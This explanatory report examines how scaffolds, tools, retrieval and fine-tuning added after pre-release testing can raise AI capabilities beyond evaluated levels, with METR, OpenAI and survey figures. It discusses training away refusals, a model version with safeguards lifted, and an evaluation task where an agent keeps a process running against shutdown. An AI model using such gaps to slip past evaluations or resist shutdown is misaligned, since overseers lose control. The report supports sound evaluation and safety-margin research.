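# Capability combinations created after evaluation by scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning

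## What is tested before release and what can be added afterwards

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. A capability is a task a model can perform, together with how well it performs that task under given conditions. The capabilities that worry developers most include helping a novice develop a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computers. Depending on the results, a developer may release the model as it is, add safeguards, limit who can use it, or hold it back.

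After release, the developer may put the model into a product with a web browser, a customer may connect it to their company's files, and an attacker may train away its refusals or give it hacking software. The developer did not test the model in any of these forms, and each may be able to do things the tested model could not. How often this happens and how large the effect is vary a good deal, and sometimes there is almost no effect.

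The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, which processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other applications. More generally, a system is a model together with its scaffold (the software that runs it), tools, data, memory and permissions. The same model can be used in systems with very different capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one new model in two configurations, so any claim about what that model can do has to specify which one. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

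### The parts of a capability evaluation

A pre-deployment capability evaluation needs a fixed model, a scaffold, a set of tasks, a score and a threshold.

The fixed model, or evaluated model, is the model exactly as the developer tested it before release. It differs from the base model, which has been through pre-training (the first, long pass over a very large body of data) but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or use tools. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that prompts the model, runs its actions, manages its context (the text it has in view) and decides when to stop. Engineers at Anthropic distinguish this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks and grades the results. They also distinguish what an agent writes from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is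 whether a reservation exists in the database.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the tasks, the score and the threshold with a biology test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about a failed run of each, 156 in total. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%. On a related test of 108 questions about errors in published protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, below the threshold of 54%. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests in this group once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI decided to treat it as "High" in biological capability.

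"High" means that the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. No test measures this directly, so the percentages are proxies, and OpenAI calls them indicative.

Some tests also give the model tools instead of only a chat window. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term agent evaluation for a test of whether a model can use tools over many turns to solve a complex problem. When OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser, it ran the model in its own coding harness with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are additional agents that handle parts of the task. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

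A score therefore applies to the whole configuration that was tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared configurations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under a scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a job into pieces and merges the answers, the rate of safe answers fell by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. This result measures safety and is little evidence about capability, but it shows that a score under one scaffold can be a poor guide to the score under another. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more capability. Its announcement *Path to Astra* (2026) also makes its headline finding conditional, stating that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

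### What people add later

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named all such additions "post-training enhancements" and tried to measure how much they help. The term covers any improvement that anyone makes after pre-training, whether before or after release. Much of this work happens before the developer runs its tests, so the results already reflect it, and only later additions can make those results out of date.

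Of the possible additions, a new scaffold requires the least from the model. Anthropic built one for writing software over several hours. One agent plans, another writes the code and a third evaluates it, while files carry the context from one session to the next. A tool is an outside program or service that the model can call, such as a browser, a terminal, a chemistry program or a calculator. Retrieval means fetching outside documents and placing them in the model's input, as when a shop's help-desk assistant looks up the current returns policy before it answers. Persistent memory is information that a system stores in one session and reads in a later one. For example, an assistant that recorded a user's nut allergy in March can avoid dishes containing nuts when it orders dinner in May.

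Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller, targeted set of data or tasks. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. People can also add a second model, such as one that turns speech into text for a model that accepts only text.

Products often add several of these at once. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Each dot has a browser and a computer in the cloud, and can use the user's connected tools, return to recurring jobs and delegate parts of the work to subagents. OpenAI reran a selection of its alignment tests (tests of whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions) in the new harness, but for biological and cyber capabilities it referred readers to the earlier results for Astra. In cybersecurity this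 matters little, since Astra had already reached "Critical", the top level. In biology Astra had stayed below Critical, so relying on the earlier results means assuming that nothing in a dot would change that. This may well be right, since some of the original biology tests gave Astra code execution, web search or specialised biology models, and OpenAI notes that persistence and teams of agents were not new.

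Who can add what depends on how the developer releases the model. Customers with online access can write their own scaffolds and connect their own tools, but the developer can monitor what they do and cut off their access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and modify the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the developer cannot recall the model. Bengio and colleagues add that an open-weight model's safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring.

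### Revealing, supplying and joining

Something added after release can reveal an ability that the model already had. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63.33%, well under the threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. That is an upper bound, because the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong. But the refusals came from training, and removing them with more training could raise the score without teaching the model any biology.

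An addition can also give a model an ability it lacked. For example, a model with no link to the outside world cannot look up yesterday's exchange rate, however it is prompted, but it can with a search tool.

An addition can also join abilities that the model already had but that nobody had used together. Suppose a model can find flaws in a program and can write attack code when given a description of a flaw. No attack results unless something passes the description from the first task to the second. A scaffold that does this creates a capability combination, meaning two or more capabilities in one system that together allow a task none of them allows alone.

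The difference matters to testers because the remedies differ. Testers can find more of a model's hidden abilities through elicitation, the effort to make a model show the most it can do on a test, for example by prompting it better or removing its refusals first. Work on the bare model doesn't help with supplied abilities, so testers have to obtain the tool or guess what tools will exist in a year. Testers can miss joined abilities even when they have an accurate score for every part.

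*STaD* (2026), a method for finding gaps in how models combine skills, is one way to notice the last problem. It scores each skill on isolated sub-tasks and also counts how many pieces of guidance a model needs to solve the complete problem. The count is zero if the model needs no guidance and minus one if it fails even with full guidance. (The paper calls this guidance scaffolding, but it means help within a question, not a harness.) If a model passes every sub-task but still needs two pieces of guidance, it probably has trouble putting the parts together.

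The field's vocabulary blurs these distinctions. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model achieves with better prompting, scaffolding, tools or fine-tuning. A wide gap can mean that the testers made too little effort, or that someone has since built a very good tool. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one policy that lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use together as elicitation methods. It gives the policy half marks on this point because the developer had not shown that its efforts would match those of the people it was worried about.

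Some developers leave a safety margin between the capability they measured and the level they consider dangerous, to allow for later improvement. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. A developer can at least estimate how wide the margin should be for hidden abilities by trying hard to elicit them and seeing how much the score changes. The right width for supplied abilities depends on things outside the model, so testing the model harder will not reveal it.

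It can be hard to tell whether an addition reveals an ability the model already had or supplies a new one. For example, many coding scaffolds make the model write a plan before it touches any code, and then hold it to the plan. If more tasks succeed, the model may already have been able to plan, or the scaffold may have supplied that ability. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that planning structure can sit in the scaffold and that training can move it into the model. Even then, it may not carry over well to other scaffolds, since every fine-tuned model in the study did worse on at least one scaffold it had not trained with. A workable rule is to credit the model if the scaffold only asks for a plan and the model writes a good one, and to credit the scaffold if a programmer wrote the plan for that kind of job into it. Real scaffolds do some of each, so a tester may be unable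 to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

### A three-step example

Suppose that a task has three steps and a tester has measured each one separately. The model completes them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02. Assume for now that the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing the task is then

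0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0162,

or 1.6%. Now someone connects a tool that does most of the third step and raises its probability to 0.8:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648.

That is 65%, forty times as high, with no change to the model. A tester who repeated the original test would get 1.6% again.

The jump is this large because one step was limiting overall success. A tool that made the first step perfect would have raised success from 1.6% to 1.8%, too little to notice. The same sort of addition can have a large effect or almost none, depending on which step it improves.

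Steps in a task may not fail independently. Some versions of a task are harder at every step, so failures at different steps tend to occur together. The effect of this dependence has limits. However the steps depend on each other, the whole task cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step, and its failure rate cannot exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole task, steps independent | Whole task, any dependence |
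|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.6% | 0% to 2% |
| Model with tool | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 60% to 80% |

The more serious problem is that the separate numbers may not hold once the steps form a chain. In a test, the third step starts from a clean and correct input, but in real use it starts from the second step's output, which may contain errors. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, which would put the true figure below 65%. Astra's 41 hours of work on the browser suggest that this weakness has shrunk since.

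A chain can also succeed more often than one would predict from the separate success rates of its steps. If a scaffold can detect whether the third step has worked, it can retry the step after each failure. With a 2% chance each time, a hundred independent attempts succeed at least once in 87% of cases, and the whole task then succeeds about 70% of the time with no new tool. This works only if every attempt has a 2% chance, whatever the task. If the model always completes the step on 2% of tasks and never on the rest, a hundred attempts succeed no more often than one. A single test score does not distinguish the two cases.

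The list of steps may be wrong as well. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra received a description of a flaw and failed to build a working attack on it. It then recalled a different known flaw in the same software and used it to get in. A tester who concluded from the first failure that the target was safe would have been wrong.

So a tester can measure every step accurately and still greatly overestimate or underestimate what the whole system can do. Testers cannot test every possible system in advance, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of additions. They therefore need to know when separate results for each capability put a bound on what the later system can do.

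## First estimates of how much a model can gain without retraining

Whether a test result still bounds what a later system can do depends partly on how much later additions improve it. Two early studies tried to measure this. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results in December 2023, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an experiment on GPT-4 in March 2024. The models they covered are several generations old, so their figures are not estimates for the models of late 2026. But researchers kept using the first study's unit of measurement, and both studies gave arguments for safety margins that still need an answer.

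### A common unit for different improvements

Davidson and colleagues sorted post-training enhancements into five categories. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something new, such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the model's input text, for example by adding a few solved problems. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. Solution choice enhancements generate many candidate answers and pick one. Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning. The categories overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several candidate answers and choose among them.

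These are hard to compare because they help on different tests. Ten more points in maths may be a larger or smaller advance than ten more points in general knowledge, and some tests don't use points at all. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. More training compute raises scores on most tests, so one can ask how much more of it would have had the same effect as the enhancement. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and defined it in four steps:

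1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p′ of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring a model without the enhancement up to p′.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 on some test means the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have. A gain of 1 means it didn't change the score. The definition assumes that developers split their compute between model size and data in the way that gives the best performance. If they didn't, the calculated gain can be badly off.

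A gain of 5 on one test also doesn't make the model as good overall as one with five times the training, because extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, while a tool like a calculator helps with arithmetic.

### Toolformer

Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about time, it outscored GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools. Its starting point, an open model called GPT-J, took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. The ratio is

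(3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.7.

Toolformer beat GPT-3 on these tests, so matching it with an unaided model would have taken more compute than GPT-3 used. The gain is therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in compute. This is a lower bound because nobody trained a series of larger unaided models to find the point where one matches Toolformer.

Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or about 262 million tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning this 6-billion-parameter model took just under 10¹⁹ operations.

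The same model with the same tools did less well on other tasks. On question answering, it beat the 66-billion-parameter model OPT, which corresponds to a gain above 7. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even though one of its tools was a translator, so a tool designed for a task may not improve performance on it.

The figure of 20 may also reflect more than the tools, because GPT-J and GPT-3 came from different developers and differed in more than size. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Two of their thirteen estimates, including the one for Toolformer, compare models from different families.

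### Gains and costs across the survey

Davidson and colleagues measured each gain by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the gains in their survey were more than fivefold and many were more than twentyfold, with a typical range of 5 to 30 times on relevant tests. Developing an enhancement usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. The compute needed to run the model varied much more, from no increase to a hundredfold increase or more.

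| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Running cost, multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: five tools | 1 to over 20 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: a web browser | over 13 on one test | about 0.01% | 1 |
| RETRO: retrieval | about 1 to 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | about 2 to over 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
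| Chain of thought: reasoning written out step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| LATS: an agent that explores several courses of action | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 to over 67 | about 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT: training to follow instructions | 1 to over 3,900 | about 0.3% | 1 |

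Several rows have a wide spread, for different reasons. RETRO looks up stored passages that resemble the text it is working on and uses them to predict what comes next. Its gain was as high as 43 on one collection of Wikipedia text, 8 to 17 on a collection of web pages, and almost nothing on two other tests. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, attributed the 43 to test passages that closely resembled text in the training data. If they are right, the figure shows how much retrieval can help when the stored text nearly contains the answer, and it would be a mistake to expect the same gain on a task whose answer nobody has written down.

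InstructGPT's 3,900 is inflated for another reason. It is based on how often human judges preferred the model's responses, and the developers had trained the model to produce responses people prefer. The same training made no difference on many standard language tests.

The estimates for chain of thought give the clearest reason for caution. The first, above 9, came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, and chain of thought more useful. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they got gains of 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. On the eighth, the calculation failed because, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Yet chain of thought helped the larger model most on that test, raising its score by more than ten percentage points.

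### Where the measure fails

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took each estimate from a single published paper, and researchers have a strong incentive to test their method where it performs well. Many of the results are lower bounds, but a lower bound on a favourable test can still be far above the gain on an ordinary one. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall picture, that cheap additions can match a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute on some tasks.

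The ratio is also undefined where a bare model cannot attempt the task at all. A language model with no connection to a laboratory robot cannot carry out a synthesis, however much compute goes into its training, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues left out estimates for many agents for this reason. This is a serious gap for safety, because the excluded additions are the ones that give a model an ability it lacked. The numbers in the table mostly measure improvement at tasks the model could already do a little.

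The survey also has little evidence on how gains combine. If they multiplied, two enhancements with gains of 20 and 10 would together give a gain of 200. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had few studies that reported results for enhancements both separately and together. One such study covered AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Six successive additions to a small version raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of them lowered the rate slightly when added.

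Lifland and colleagues, who wrote their follow-up for the organisation SaferAI, had to fill this gap with guesses. They counted the largest gain in full, raised the next largest to the power 0.6, the one after that to the power 0.36, and so on. On this rule, gains of 20 and 10 combine to

20 × 10^0.6 ≈ 80.

They chose the 0.6 largely by judgement, and one of their few data points suggests that it may be too low. On a question-answering test, LATS alone had a gain of about 400, and ReAct, a simpler scaffold, had a gain of about 4. The two together had a gain of about 1,800, so the gains roughly multiplied. These figures are extrapolated from very few scores, and the absolute numbers can't be trusted. The trend line they drew for all enhancements together rose about tenfold a year, but their main conclusion was that the data were insufficient and that someone should run experiments.

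### The argument for a safety margin

If enhancements that cost less than 1% as much as training can improve a model as much as several times the training compute would, a test result is only a lower bound on what the model could do. A developer who waits until measured capability reaches a dangerous level would then act too late. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended that developers test with the best enhancements available and leave a safety margin for later ones.

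A developer can build in such a margin by changing what counts as a pass. Davidson and colleagues cited Anthropic, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) had set a margin of six times the compute, mainly to prevent a model in training from passing a dangerous level between two tests. Davidson and colleagues applied the idea of a margin to improvements that other people make after release, which are harder to plan for because the developer does not decide when they stop.

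The survey does not propose a width for the safety margin. Anthropic's sixfold margin is near the bottom of the survey's typical range of 5 to 30, but this does not show that the margin was too thin. The range measures gains over a model without the enhancement, while a margin only has to cover gains that remain after a test that already used the best enhancements. The survey does not estimate those remaining gains. Width was still an issue in 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked down one developer for promising to allow for such improvements without giving the size of its buffer.

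Davidson and colleagues also said that developers might need a smaller safety margin if they monitored how customers used a model and blocked risky enhancements. Developers cannot do this with open-weight models.

They also argued that far more groups can make these improvements than can train a frontier model. They estimated that the compute to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organisations could afford. One per cent of that is $500,000, and 0.01%, which is what some of the fine-tuning in the survey cost, is $5,000. Thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups can afford $5,000. A government that monitored large concentrations of AI chips would notice someone training a new frontier model but not someone fine-tuning an existing one.

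This comparison covers only compute, and some of the entries that used the least compute took a great deal of human work. One method for training a model to check mathematical reasoning used about 0.001% of pre-training compute, but it also needed 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Even at five seconds each, that is over 1,100 hours. The assumption that post-training takes a tiny share of training compute is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training for GPT-5. Improvements that cost $5,000 are still possible, but the developer may have spent far more on the same kind of work before anyone else gets the model.

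### METR's experiment on GPT-4

METR directly measured how much it could improve agents built on one family of models. It had in mind later improvements by a developer that keeps working on its model between tests, or by outsiders, especially any who steal the model's parameters.

The test set had 195 tasks, most of them moderately easy, in 12 families. An agent might have to solve a programming puzzle, repair a broken server, or keep a process running while another program tries to shut it down. Two of the tasks were simple hacking exercises. Questions and estimation problems carried about 61% of the weight. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and its performance had levelled off by that point.

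METR ran six GPT-4 agents, ordered by sophistication. The first three shared a basic scaffold that let the model run commands and Python code. They differed only in the version of GPT-4 they used: the base model, OpenAI's initial March 2023 release and its June 2023 update. Comparing these three isolates the effect of OpenAI's post-training.

The other three agents kept the June model and changed the software around it. The first used OpenAI's own format for calling tools. The second added browsing, file editing, vision and tools for structured reasoning. The third also had a reward model, a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings to judge possible actions. At each step, this agent generated eight actions and took the one the reward model rated highest.

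The base model succeeded on 5% (±2 points) of the tasks, and the June model in the same scaffold succeeded on 30% (±6). That rise was about as large as METR's gain from replacing the older GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. All of METR's own additions then raised the success rate to 38% (±6), but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

An improvement that is not statistically significant may still be real. If the two measurements were independent, the gain from METR's work could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. The upper end would be one and a half times the June model's score in the basic scaffold. METR's additions look small mainly in comparison with OpenAI's.

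METR also ran two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. With the same model, both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold, so more elaborate scaffolding can lower a model's performance as well as raise it.

METR concluded fairly firmly that testers should not evaluate a raw base model, because training it to follow instructions and act as an agent makes a large difference. It concluded tentatively that once a developer has done this training competently, making the model dramatically more capable is not easy.

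METR had good reasons to call the second conclusion tentative. The tasks did not test dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI may have put less effort into the skills those capabilities require, which would leave others more room to improve them. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, whereas someone who stole a model's weights or used an open-weight model could change every parameter. METR also did not try several obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. These limits suggest that 8 points is too low. Other choices probably made the measured differences too large. METR had picked tasks on which it expected these agents to differ, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so that model's 5% was probably lower than it could have been.

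### Turning the result into an adjustment

The protocol that METR (2024) published with the experiment treats the elicitation gap as a correction to a score. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one before. The agent's success rates at all levels add up to a number L, which converts into a time horizon in hours:

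H = 4^L ÷ 60.

For example, an agent with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero beyond has an L of 3.34 and an H of about 1.7 hours. If the developer expects later work on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning to add half a level, L becomes 3.84 and H doubles to about 3.4 hours. The developer should compare its danger threshold with the 3.4 hours it expects, not the 1.7 hours it measured.

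The half level is only an illustration. METR offered its GPT-4 results as a rough guide to the correction and did not recommend a general figure. It said that the correction depends on the decision, and that a developer planning to publish a model's parameters, for example, has to allow for fine-tuning by anyone who downloads them.

### Before the test or after it

The two studies' different starting points explain most of the difference between gains worth 5 to 30 times the training compute and an uncertain gain of 8 points. Davidson and colleagues often started from models with little or no post-training, such as GPT-J and PaLM. The largest gain in their table came from training a model to follow instructions, which was already standard practice when they wrote. METR's series includes both starting points, and OpenAI's post-training accounted for 25 of the 33 points between the first agent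 and the last.

Much of the gain may therefore come before a competent evaluation rather than after it. METR's protocol includes a useful check for competence, which is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. If so, the testers have more work to do; otherwise, the remaining margin can be narrower than the survey's figures suggest.

Later evidence partly supports this. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the compute-equivalent gain to o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. On a test of difficult science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9, probably for less than 20% more training compute. OpenAI had built into the released model what was a prompting trick in the 2023 survey. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano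 and Abbé, 2026) suggested that training models as coding agents substitutes for much of the scaffolding that engineers used to build by hand.

But o1 is also a counterexample when viewed from the perspective of the older model, GPT-4o. Competent elicitation covers the techniques that exist at the time, and the tenfold gain came from a training method that OpenAI had not yet introduced when people tested GPT-4o at its release. Had GPT-4o been an open-weight model, others could have tried to add the same kind of training later.

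METR's own series includes a smaller example of this. The June version of GPT-4 was an update to a model that the public had been using since March, so some of OpenAI's post-training came after release. A developer can address this by testing every update, but that does not help when a customer connects the model to a laboratory robot or a specialised database. METR's experiment used general-purpose tools and moderately easy tasks, so it gives almost no indication of how much such a connection would add to the model's capabilities.

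## Experiments that change only the scaffold around a fixed model

METR's experiment with GPT-4 left open how much a better scaffold can add to a model that its developer has already trained to act as an agent. In 2026 several groups tested this by changing the scaffold around a fixed model. Their results differ mostly because they changed different things and used different baselines. METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds it compared, while a study of question answering found gaps of up to 28 percentage points. Two other groups found that some scaffolds use 40 or even 100 times the resources of others for the same work.

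### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

Anthropic tunes its coding scaffold, Claude Code, for its own models, and OpenAI does the same with Codex, so METR's general-purpose scaffolds might understate what those models can do. In February 2026 METR reported a test of this, comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with earlier runs of the same models in its own scaffolds. The earlier Opus 4.5 runs used ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. The earlier GPT-5 runs used Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice before every action, other copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

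METR compared scaffolds by the agent's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks the agent completes about half the time. It randomly resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold had the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

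The token budget probably doesn't explain this result, since quadrupling Claude Code's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. The setting might explain it, because people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex while they work, but METR's tasks run with nobody present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, even though there was no user to respond. METR also thought that Codex might suit GPT-5-Codex, a variant of the model, better than GPT-5. It doubted that this better fit would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter a lot for a safety margin.

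METR's comparison, like most others, did not include a rerun of the same scaffold. Agents' results vary from run to run, so two scaffolds will give somewhat different scores even if neither is better. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the differences between scaffolds with the differences between reruns of the same scaffold. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

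On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model reversed 26%. Liu and Han compared scaffolds more precisely for four of the models on a larger set of 447 tasks, and in eight of the twelve comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 95.1% of these tasks in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Scores this high leave little room for any scaffold to help, but Claude Code also had no lead on the 45 hardest tasks.

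One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model that scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. The likely reason is that when a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 33 tasks failed after such cut-offs. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with which OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

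Liu and Han also showed that a single run can easily mislead. In the first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when the researchers combined the two runs. With 45 tasks, an experiment would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time.

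*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers a wider collection of benchmarks, suggests a similar average. It estimated one effect for each model and one for each scaffold, and the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects. An average like this can hide cases such as Qwen in OpenCode, where the model and scaffold work badly together.

### Giving the model a command line

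Brilliantov and colleagues separated the parts of a scaffold more carefully. They used about 30 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions in which an agent trains a predictor on supplied data and can earn the medal a human entrant would have won with the same score. All the scaffolds they compared had the same models, hardware and time.

In the most restricted version, the model received a description of the task and the data and replied with a complete program. The scaffold ran the program and returned any error messages, but the model could not inspect the data or try anything out. The next version gave the model files and a command line, so it could do both. This change had the largest effect in the study and greatly improved the results of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two leading open-weight models.

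Adding more organisation to the scaffold helped much less. Brilliantov and colleagues tried four rules for deciding which earlier attempt, if any, the model should build on, and found no significant difference between them. They then dropped the outer program and let the model work in a single 24-hour session. This simple scaffold, Malena, earned medals in 59.4% of runs, about 7 to 12 percentage points more than the four rules. On a harder subset, one agent earned medals in 55.7% of runs, compared with 33.3% for three agents that could message each other.

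The last test compared Malena with four published scaffolds built for this kind of work. The table gives the percentage of runs that earned a medal.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 | not run |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | not run | 20.0 | 22.2 | not run |

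No elaborate scaffold significantly beat the simple one with any of the first three models, but the choice of scaffold still mattered a great deal. GLM 5.2's medal rate ranged from 24.4% to 62.5% depending on the scaffold, so a tester who chose the most elaborate-looking one could have measured less than half the rate the model could reach. Gemma 4, the weakest model, was an exception. MLEvolve, which searches through a tree of candidate programs, placed it about 10 percentile points higher against human competitors than Malena did, although the difference in medals was not significant.

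One of Malena's few extras, a tool that shows the model how much time is left and how busy the hardware is, probably helped. Removing it along with a tool for running background jobs lowered the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%, while removing only the background-job tool did no harm. But the medal rate fell by more than 10 points when the scaffold interrupted the model with messages about the elapsed time.

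Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena, so they may have tuned it better than the rival scaffolds, although they repaired faults in those scaffolds and tested alternative settings. They did only three or four 24-hour runs per task, which leaves wide uncertainty in their results. The tasks may also favour a simple scaffold, because an agent can measure its progress by testing its predictor on data it has set aside, and many real tasks don't provide such feedback.

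### The gap of 28 points

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a very different main result. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each. He publicly registered his predictions and analysis before collecting the data, which limits the freedom to pick a flattering result afterwards.

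The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, a planner wrote the next steps, an actor carried them out and a rater decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out in a fresh prompt. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. He found this pattern among Anthropic's models at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for the small Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. At Level 2, Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap at 28 points, compared with 26 for Haiku 4.5 and 22 for Sonnet 4.6.

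The design complicates that second result. ReAct had a browser that the model had to operate, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the tools as well as the scaffold's way of organising the work. The planner-actor-rater and plan-then-execute scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the organisation. These are the percentages of correct answers at Level 2, among the attempts that finished:

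| Model | ReAct, with a browser | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Gap between the two with the same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 52.9 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 2.5 |
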